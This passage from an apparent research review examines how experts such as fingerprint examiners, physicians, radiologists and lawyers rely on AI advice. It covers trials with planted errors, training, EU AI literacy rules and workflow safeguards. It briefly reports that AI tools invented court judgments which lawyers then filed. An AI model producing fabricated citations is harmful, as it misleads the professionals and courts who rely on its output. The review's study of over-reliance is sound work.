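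They compare their result with an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The experiment found no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert, so people may be just as selective with human advisers. A stereotype is also a different kind of prior belief from professional knowledge, and preferring advice that fits a stereotype is much harder to defend.

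### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) can search millions of prints on file for similar ones. It returns a ranked list of candidates, and a human examiner decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the ranking influences that decision in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

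Their experiment was unusually realistic because the 23 participants, all qualified examiners, believed they were doing casework. In the main experiment, each examiner received 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

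The examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches by ruling them out or calling them inconclusive. A match's position in the list made no significant difference on its own. They missed 26.2% of the matches at the top and 26.3% at the bottom, with slightly higher rates in between.

A match's position in the list did matter when examiners were quick (p = 0.007). If Dror and Wertheim measured times in seconds and used natural logarithms, their model predicts that an examiner who spends 20 seconds on a true match will miss it 42% of the time at the top of the list and 55% of the time lower down. At 150 seconds, the predicted miss rate is about 28% in either position. Examiners also spent longer on a match when it was at the top.

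Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that they found only a correlation, which doesn't prove that haste causes errors. An examiner who sees what looks like an obvious difference will reject a print quickly, and if a smudge caused the difference, the decision will be both fast and wrong. Giving that examiner another two minutes might not help.

It is also reasonable for examiners to look harder at the top candidate, because a system that ranks prints by similarity should usually put a true match near the top. Nobody had told the examiners that this ranking was different.

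False identifications were much rarer than misses but could have worse consequences, such as implicating an innocent person. There were 49, mostly involving the first or second candidate. Dror and Wertheim thought 37 of these might be clerical errors, because the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list. The other 12 amount to 0.02% of comparisons, or about one in every 300 lists. The percentage makes the errors seem rarer than they were, because the lists contained an average of 15 candidates. Even an examiner who identified the wrong person in every list would have a false identification rate of only about 6.7%.

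Examiners may have chosen top candidates because the computer ranked them highly or because those prints looked most like the one from the crime scene. Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity can't explain this, because examiners made some of these errors when the true match was lower on the same list. But an examiner who had missed the true match could still have picked the most similar of the remaining prints, which the computer would have ranked near the top.

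A second experiment is more helpful because the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. False identifications were still concentrated near the top, and in lists of ten they were more common when the order was shuffled. This suggests that rank itself had an effect, but there were only 31 such errors, and the analysis of position combined shuffled and unshuffled lists. In a third experiment, the position of the true match had no overall effect on how often examiners missed it (p = 0.88), and the more complex results were partly the opposite of those predicted.

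These examiners had not formed a conclusion of their own before they saw the list, so following its order is closer to automation bias, or to anchoring on the machine's answer, than to confirmation bias.

The search itself may create a greater danger. Suppose one unrelated print in a million is similar enough to fool an examiner. An examiner who compares a crime-scene print with those of ten local suspects will almost never see such a print, but a database of ten million prints will contain about ten, and the computer will move them towards the top of its list of candidates. Dror and Wertheim point out that this kind of search found the remarkably similar print that led to a mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing case.

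The computer and the examiner both judge prints by similarity, so they are likely to be wrong about the same ones. This makes the examiner's agreement with the computer weaker evidence than it seems, as in the earlier example of overlapping errors. An explanation that highlighted the matching ridges wouldn't solve this, because those ridges really would look alike.

### Data scientists and their own tools

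Doctors, police officers and fingerprint examiners usually know much more about their cases than about the AI, while data scientists often know more about the AI. That knowledge doesn't necessarily make data scientists more critical readers of explanations. *Sensible AI* (2022) reports that a background in machine learning gives people preset expectations, which can lead them to use explanations too much or too little.

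*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used an explanation tool on a practical task. Most used it successfully to answer questions, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how common each answer is before anyone looks at the case).

This is a serious gap, because the same evidence can justify very different conclusions:

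odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose the factors in an explanation multiply the odds of a disease by ten. If half of similar patients have the disease, the probability rises from 50% to 91%. If only 1% have it, the probability rises to 9%. Someone who reads only the list of factors could find the diagnosis equally convincing in both cases.

Ten interviews can't show how common such misunderstandings are, and the researchers designed the study to compare ways of presenting explanations, not to test whether practitioners would accept wrong advice. But the practitioners' difficulties suggest that people who know how to build models and can operate an explanation tool may still misunderstand the explanations it produces.

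### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have filed court documents citing judgments that an AI invented. A citation is one of the easiest explanations to check, because a search for an invented judgment finds nothing, yet in each case someone relied on a source without verifying it. No researcher planted these errors, and they had real consequences, so they are evidence that practising experts sometimes skip even a simple check.

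We can't tell from such cases how often lawyers skip checking citations. Suppose courts have identified 1,000 filings with invented citations. If AI had put invented citations into 2,000 drafts, lawyers would have missed half of those drafts, but if it had put them into 100,000, lawyers would have missed only 1%. Nobody records the drafts that lawyers corrected before filing, so we don't know which is closer to the truth. A growing number of cases could mean that lawyers are becoming careless, that more of them are using AI, or that judges and opponents have started checking.

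The errors that come to light are also a biased sample. An opponent can expose an invented judgment in minutes, but has to read a real one carefully to see that it doesn't support the argument. Court records will therefore tend to miss real judgments cited for arguments they don't support. These judgments resemble the passages that seem to have misled physicians in the dermatology experiment.

These cases do not show confirmation bias either. A lawyer might accept an invented judgment because it supports the client, but a lawyer who checks nothing would file it too. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could give lawyers AI research memos that include invented judgments, some helpful to the client and some harmful. If lawyers looked up the harmful ones more often, that would suggest they were checking selectively.

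### Which medical findings recur in other fields?

Of the medical findings, the preference for agreement has the most support in other fields. Property professionals, police officers and job counsellors all showed signs of it. As in medicine, none of these results distinguishes bias from sensible use of a second opinion.

Explanations had no detectable effect on police officers' trust, just as they often had none on doctors' decisions. In the property experiment, however, explanations changed beliefs that the AI's estimates alone had barely changed. The medical experiments described earlier would have missed such a change because they measured doctors' decisions about the case at hand, not their beliefs afterwards.

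The fingerprint experiments only partly match the mammography results. Radiologists missed far more cancers when the AI failed to flag them, but fingerprint examiners missed true matches about equally often whether the match was at the top or bottom of the list, except when they worked quickly.

Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians wrong advice, with and without an explanation. None of these experiments outside medicine did the same with practising experts, or reported whether the most experienced professionals were harder to mislead. So far, the evidence that explanations rarely help experts reject wrong advice, and that experience offers some protection, comes almost entirely from medicine.

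## Does training experts about AI errors help?

Most of the clinicians in Jabbour's heatmap experiment did not know that patients' demographics could bias an AI. Training can teach clinicians facts like this, but knowing how AI fails in general may not help them notice a particular failure. In one trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when a language model's advice contained errors. But every physician in the trial had taken the training, so we can't tell how they would have done without it.

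### What the training contains

Qazi and colleagues ran that trial in 2025 and later published it in a journal. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Physicians needed at least ten hours of instruction with hands-on practice to take part, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

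Teaching professionals about specific AI errors is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which doesn't help them identify which answer is wrong. A lawyer who knows that language models invent court judgments knows to look up each one they cite. Radiologists could compare heatmaps from a sound model with heatmaps from a flawed one, though they might have to repeat this for each new system.

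*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians with simulations in which the AI's output is deliberately wrong. It also recommends teaching them to assess the patient before seeing the output and to pause when the output conflicts with the patient's condition. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, suggest a library of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses.

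This kind of practice gives experts feedback that ordinary work does not. In the earlier example, a radiologist learned of about five AI errors in 1,000 cases. The same radiologist would see 20 errors in a library of 40 cases, half of them with wrong advice.

However, people who practise on so many errors may come to expect them. Suppose training leads doctors to reject 70% of wrong advice instead of 50%, but also to reject 10% of right advice instead of 5%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctors will catch 10 more errors per 1,000 cases but reject about 48 more correct recommendations. Trainers could reduce this problem by telling participants how often the AI is wrong in real use.

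Trainers can also go over the cases in which a participant and the AI disagreed, show who was right and ask whether the explanation contained signs of the error. They should include some cases of agreement too, because otherwise participants will never see the mistakes they share with the AI.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For 22 of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

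| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The groups' reasoning scores differed by 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference for the first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

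The planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points despite their training. But Qazi and colleagues randomised the errors, not the training, so the trial can't show whether training reduced the damage. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, training prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost fewer, it made things worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only physicians with AI training, but it tested a change in how they worked.

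### Lost help or harmful advice?

The 14-point gap doesn't measure how often physicians followed wrong advice either. One group got good advice on all six cases, while the other got wrong advice on three of them. The second group would probably have scored lower even if it had spotted every error, because it would have had to solve those three cases without help.

The same team had already tested how much AI helps trained physicians in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. All the physicians completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognise AI mistakes, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works. The researchers then randomly chose who could use the language model. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points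 (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

Losing 27.5 points on half of the cases would lower a physician's average by 13.75 points, almost exactly the gap in the later trial. Physicians who recognised every planted error and then worked alone could therefore have produced the same result. The match is partly luck, because the two trials may have differed in their cases and physicians, and some participants in the later one never consulted ChatGPT. Some physicians probably did follow the errors, but the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of good advice.

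If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians who received errors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases. To find out whether the errors lowered their accuracy, Qazi and colleagues would need to know how often similar physicians diagnose those cases correctly without AI.

The trial of access to AI did not test whether training helps either, though its abstract says the result underscores "the critical need for AI education". One way to look for an effect of training is to compare it with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial that did not require an AI course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians in Goh's trial scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically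 significant.

| | Trained physicians in Pakistan | Physicians in Goh's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 42.6% | 74% |
| Gain from access to AI | 27.5 points | 2 points |
| AI alone, compared with physicians without AI | About 39 points higher | 16 points higher |
| Share of the AI's advantage that physicians gained | About 70% | About 13% |

This result could mean that training taught physicians to use the AI well, but it could also arise because physicians who score 43% on their own have more reason to follow an AI than physicians who score 74%, whatever their training. A large gain also doesn't prove that physicians checked the AI's answers carefully, since deferring to it more often can also raise scores.

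The trained physicians seem to have contributed something of their own. LUMS reports that they outscored the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of these higher scores could be due to chance, since scores vary from case to case.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning, so the lower scores in the flawed-advice trial were not necessarily caused by automation bias. A misleading letter from a referring doctor might have had the same effect.

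To test for automation bias, researchers could give two groups of physicians the same incorrect advice, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. If the advice did more harm when physicians thought it came from an AI, that would be evidence of automation bias. If it did equal harm in both groups, the problem would be that physicians give too much weight to advice in general.

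The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues made a similar comparison. Its 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors each received wrong advice on two of eight chest X-rays. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and told others that the same advice came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels, by amounts that did not differ significantly (p = 0.39 for radiologists and 0.11 for the others).

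That result supports the objection but doesn't settle whether it holds for Qazi's physicians. The margins of error allow for a moderate difference between the labels. Emergency physicians might also be less willing to question an "experienced radiologist" than an ordinary colleague. And the doctors in that study weren't selected for their training in AI, though such training might make people warier of an AI than of a colleague.

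If doctors accept a colleague's mistakes as readily as an AI's, a course on how language models fail covers only part of the problem. Practice in assessing a case before reading anyone's advice would address over-trust in both colleagues and AI.

A hospital that wanted to save effort by training only the doctors who are easily misled would need many test cases per doctor to identify them. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, each radiologist saw only two cases with wrong advice; 28% misdiagnosed both, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, we would expect 25% to get both wrong and 25% to get both right. The differences between radiologists may therefore be mostly due to chance.

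### Experiments that varied the training

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomised training among high-school seniors rather than experts. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and reading the text did not reduce this. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, students who had read the text were more likely to reject correct advice.

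The text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell which advice to doubt. The same warning might help experts more, because a warning to check advice is only useful to people who can check it. But a short text is much weaker training than 20 hours of instruction and practice.

Simply telling people to be sceptical can also backfire. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Telling them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

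A workshop with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. Those 76 learned why language models make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

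| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a prompt that lacked information | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The increase in follow-up questions is the most encouraging result, because those pupils did something about a poor answer. Workshop pupils also distinguished better between correct and incorrect answers. The evidence that they became better at recognising poor prompts is weaker. They rejected more prompts overall, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor ones (p = 0.23), so they may just have become more cautious.

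The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. We also can't conclude that practice works better than reading, because Clerc's pupils and Puppart and Aru's students did different tasks.

Medical schools have begun to combine lectures on AI with practice using it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The weakest students gained the most, though students who do badly on a first attempt often improve on a second one anyway.

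Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students who did not change did. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. But they asked students how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped, and anyone who changed their mind after using it could truthfully say it had influenced them. The pilot also had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture prevented any mistakes. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding a discussion led by teaching staff afterwards.

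### Teaching people about their own biases

Some training covers the user's thinking instead of the AI's failures. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes several tendencies that clinicians could learn about, including confirmation bias and automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly because it is usually reliable. Knowing about these tendencies may not be enough, because people can't simply decide to stop being biased. Dror calls the belief that they can the "illusion of control."

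General debiasing training can reduce bias, and some of its effects last. Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a training game or an instructional video reduced several biases, including confirmation bias, and that much of the improvement remained about two months later. The game let people make biased judgments, showed them what they had done and gave them more practice. In a later experiment, Sellier and colleagues gave business students a case to solve and found that those who had already had such training were less likely to choose a poor solution that confirmed their first hypothesis.

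Those results suggest that similar practice might help experts who review AI advice, but neither experiment tested this. A doctor who learns to look for evidence against a first diagnosis might do the same when an AI agrees with it. But the doctor might instead treat the AI's explanation as a second opinion and see no need to check further.

We know less about how long the effects of training on AI errors last. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils after only two days and call for longer studies. Doctors who use a reliable system for months may become less alert because they see few errors. What they learned can also go out of date when a developer changes the model, even if they remember all of it.

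### What the EU AI Act requires

Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to take measures on AI literacy, but a 2026 amendment weakened that duty. The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and states that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

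The duty applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, such as hospitals that use them. It covers their staff and anyone else who operates AI systems on their behalf. Organisations must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. EU lawmakers said that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller companies.

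Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the law doesn't prescribe a format for training or require a certificate. It recommends keeping records of what staff were taught, checking whether the training met its aims and offering refresher courses when systems change. It also warns that poor AI literacy could count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

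Article 4 does not require staff to practise on planted errors or show that they can reject wrong advice. A hospital's attendance records would therefore help show that it had taken measures, but not that its radiologists had become better at catching mistakes. To learn whether they had, the hospital would have to test them with both right and wrong advice and compare them with colleagues who had not yet taken the course.

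## Which ways of working make experts verify?

Training leaves it to professionals to remember to check. A hospital or agency can instead change the order of the work, the screen or the advice, so that checking becomes part of the job. Researchers have proposed five main ways to do this:

| Practice | What happens | Problem it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | The expert records an answer before seeing the AI's | Automation bias and anchoring on the AI's answer |
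| Cognitive forcing | An extra step makes the expert think, such as writing down a reason | Accepting advice without checking |
| Checkable evidence | The system shows material that the expert can compare with the case | Over-reliance on plausible explanations |
| Warning signals | The system marks advice that may be wrong | Over-reliance on wrong advice |
| Withheld advice | The AI gives no advice on some cases | Over-reliance on poor advice, and experts' neglect of good advice |

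### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI

An expert who reads the case and records an answer before seeing the AI's can't be influenced by the AI during that first reading. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that tested this way of working with 19 radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's finding agreed with the AI less often, and found it less helpful, than those who saw the finding alongside the X-ray. Both ways of working took about the same time.

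Less agreement is an improvement only if the radiologists were mostly rejecting wrong findings. Results were less encouraging in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, where radiologists without heatmaps followed deliberately wrong advice almost as often when they read the mammogram first as when they saw the advice first.

Writing down an answer may also make people more attached to it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. They gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation did not raise accuracy further (48.8%), but it did raise their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

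The screen showed participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they gained only about a third of what they could have gained by always adopting its answer. Each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 42%. For example, if someone with a confidence of 2 had a 60% chance of switching to the AI's answer, someone with a confidence of 4 would have a chance of about 34%.

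That could be stubbornness, or good sense if confident answers were more often right. A second experiment by the same team gives a rough comparison, because its participants saw the AI's answer from the start. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI that was right 60% of the time, while people without AI scored 24.6%, so they gained most of the accuracy the AI could add. The people and puzzles were different, but the contrast fits the idea that committing to an answer first makes people follow an AI less. Following it less would help experts who are more accurate than the AI and harm those who are less accurate.

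Recording an answer first doesn't expose a mistake that the expert and the AI share, and the AI's agreement may make the expert more confident in it. But the record lets a hospital calculate RAIR and RSR for its own staff, which it can't do from final decisions alone.

### Steps that force people to think

Recording an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means building a step into the workflow that makes people think before they see or accept AI advice. Doctors tried to reduce diagnostic errors this way before anyone applied the idea to AI. Bach and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which Sherbino and colleagues taught cognitive forcing strategies to medical students and found no reduction in their diagnostic errors, but those students had to remember to use the strategies.

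In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which much of the later research on AI advice cites, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos built the steps into the screen instead. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and others had to click to ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Participants were recruited online, so the experiment can't show whether experts would benefit or tolerate the inconvenience.

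### What the extra steps would cost an eye clinic

Bach and colleagues studied how ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark used an AI that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It labels each photograph green, yellow or red according to how many lesions it finds. The researchers interviewed seven doctors and watched three of them at work.

When every photograph had a green label, the doctors spent about 5 seconds on each one instead of about 15. One doctor said the colours didn't matter, except when all of a patient's photographs were green. Yet a colleague had seen the system give a green label to a photograph showing a large tumour. The system looks only for two signs of diabetic damage, so a green label doesn't rule out a tumour.

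The researchers then built a prototype with three extra steps:

- It hid the AI's labels until the doctor had entered an assessment.
- If the doctor reported an abnormality, it asked for a written reason before showing the AI's result.
- If the doctor found nothing but the AI did, it showed the AI's finding and let the doctor reconsider.

Six ophthalmologists went through the prototype. Three thought it would improve accuracy but slow them down, and the other three could not imagine their diagnoses becoming more accurate. Four thought seeing the AI's contrary finding would help most to avoid missing something. The written reasons were unpopular because doctors already record their findings in the patient's notes, and one doctor rejected them as inefficient.

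Judging by the observed times, having doctors record an answer before they see the labels could add an hour for every 36 patients. Each patient has ten photographs, so a doctor who spends 15 seconds on each instead of 5 needs another 100 seconds per patient. The radiologists in Fogliato's study lost no time by recording an answer first, perhaps because they read each X-ray fully either way. But the ophthalmologists were using the green labels to go faster, so hiding the labels would remove much of the reason for having the system.

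Bach and colleagues suggest using such steps periodically instead of constantly. If the prototype hid the labels for one patient in ten, the extra time would fall from an hour to six minutes. But a doctor who knew which patients had hidden labels might be careful only with those patients.

The prototype also has a weakness. When the doctor and the AI both find nothing, it displays a message confirming that they agree, which the researchers added because doctors had said they found such agreement comforting. If both are wrong, this false confirmation could leave a disease undetected. Asking for a second look at a random sample of patients for whom both found nothing would take time too, but it would target mistakes that the other steps don't address.

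Bach and colleagues reported what six doctors in one department thought of the steps, but they did not measure accuracy, so their study does not show whether the steps work.

### Evidence that experts can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it helps people verify the AI's answer. If an AI warns that a patient is allergic to penicillin and links to the entry in the patient's record, a doctor can check the warning in seconds. If the AI instead estimates the patient's risk of dying at 30% and lists five weighted factors, the doctor can confirm that each factor is present but still can't tell whether 30% is right.

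This standard differs from faithfulness, because the allergy record is useful even if the model never consulted it. The argument also implies that explanations will often fail, because many professional judgments can't be checked quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

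Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want researchers to focus on verifying outputs instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. They use "verification" to mean systematic testing, in which qualified experts compare a system's predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes. Such testing can show whether a hospital should buy a system, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether a particular answer is wrong.

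Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives Fok and Weld some support. In it, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who also saw its written explanation chose the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer. In the visual puzzles, people with written explanations chose correctly only 16.2% of the time when the AI was wrong. This was the lowest rate of any group, but the groups did not differ significantly.

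A logical argument is easier to check than a description of a visual pattern because a reader can compare it with the question line by line. But people who saw explanations by human experts, which should have been just as easy to check, corrected only 36.2% of the AI's wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy in the logic experiment. One may be a copying error, so the statistical support for the difference in corrections is uncertain.

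### Comparing an X-ray with confirmed examples

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to make chest X-ray advice easier to verify. The system shows the AI's diagnosis alongside four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it. The doctor compares them with the patient's X-ray and accepts the diagnosis only if they match.

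In the test, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options. Three X-rays came with no AI advice, three with a diagnosis only, three with a diagnosis and an optional heatmap, and three with a diagnosis and the confirmed examples. The AI correctly diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 45% | 24% |
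| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples did not help physicians reject wrong diagnoses. The examples' advantage when the AI was right is also uncertain, since each accuracy figure has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. Solomon and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70% with the examples, but that figure covers only X-rays where the AI was right. If we combine the X-rays where the AI was right with those where it was wrong, overall accuracy is about 55% with the examples, 52% with a heatmap or the diagnosis alone, and 38% without AI.

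The method is named after its two safeguards. The system has to retrieve suitable images, and the physician has to recognise the match. Only the physician's check can catch a wrong diagnosis. If the AI wrongly diagnoses fluid around the lungs, the system will still find four genuine examples of it. The physician then has to notice that the patient's X-ray looks different, without seeing what the correct diagnosis would look like. Also showing examples of the AI's second choice would make the comparison fairer.

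When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate as they were without it. Solomon and colleagues infer from this that the physicians relied on their own expertise. But the physicians got only 24% of those X-rays right without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Many physicians may have replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's.

The method did look best when physicians felt unsure. Their accuracy was then roughly 30% with the examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with a heatmap. However, physicians rated their confidence after seeing the AI's output, so the examples may have changed which cases they felt unsure about. Comparing four extra images probably adds little time, but it takes longer than glancing at a heatmap, and the doctor has to do it whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

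### Warning lights

A warning signal could save experts effort by showing them which advice to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi's team tested such a signal with 72 physicians in Pakistan who had training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

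Half of the design was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. The other half was a traffic light for each recommendation, together with a numerical rating. According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
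- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the reminder and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, errors planted in the advice had lowered scores by 14 points. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so we can't conclude that the reminder and lights recover half of that loss. We also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the reminder.

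The physicians may have checked the flagged advice more carefully, or they may have trusted the light the way others trust the AI. Either would raise scores as long as the light was right. The difference matters when the light is wrong, and the overall score doesn't show what happened in those cases.

The signal probably looked better in the study than it would in practice, because the three models were rating planted errors that none of them had made. A real ChatGPT mistake is one that a language model has already produced as a plausible answer. One of the three raters belongs to the same family as the model that gave the advice, and the other two may have learned the same misconceptions from similar text. Agreement between the models would then be weaker evidence than it seems, as it is when a doctor's errors overlap with an AI's.

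The trial's recommendations were also wrong far more often than a usable system's would be. Suppose a signal flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of the warnings are justified. If only 5% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations will produce 230 warnings, and only 40 of them (17%) will be justified. Physicians who see about five false alarms for every real one may stop paying attention to the warnings.

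The signal would also miss ten of the 50 errors. The Danish ophthalmologists tended to hurry through green photographs, which suggests that physicians would check these ten errors less than if there were no light at all. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers missed far more cancers when the AI had not marked them. A strict rule for green, like the one in this trial, limits this risk but leaves most recommendations orange, and an orange light gives the physician little information.

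Researchers could test whether physicians over-rely on the light by deliberately showing the wrong colour on some cases. If physicians with a falsely reassuring light caught fewer errors than physicians with no light, they would have shifted from over-relying on the AI to over-relying on the light. Checking the light takes a physician only a glance, but the hospital would have to run three more models for every recommendation.

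### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI can also withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. This removes some bad advice, but it may change how people treat the advice they still get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested for such a change with 455 people recruited online, who made eight personal finance decisions. Half of the participants, or slightly more, saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions, while the others received advice every time. Everyone gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

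| Changed their answer to the AI's | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower self-rated expertise | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between people with higher and lower self-rated expertise (p = 0.016), although the fall in the lower group was not significant by itself. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing an AI's advice with their own view, and that withholding some advice gives them a rest. People who feel less sure may miss having the guidance.

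These "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, not finance professionals. The advice was always right, so the experiment measured how willing participants were to follow good advice and can't show whether anyone checked it. Each question had two equally good answers, and if a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other. Some of those who accepted the advice had therefore switched from one good answer to another.

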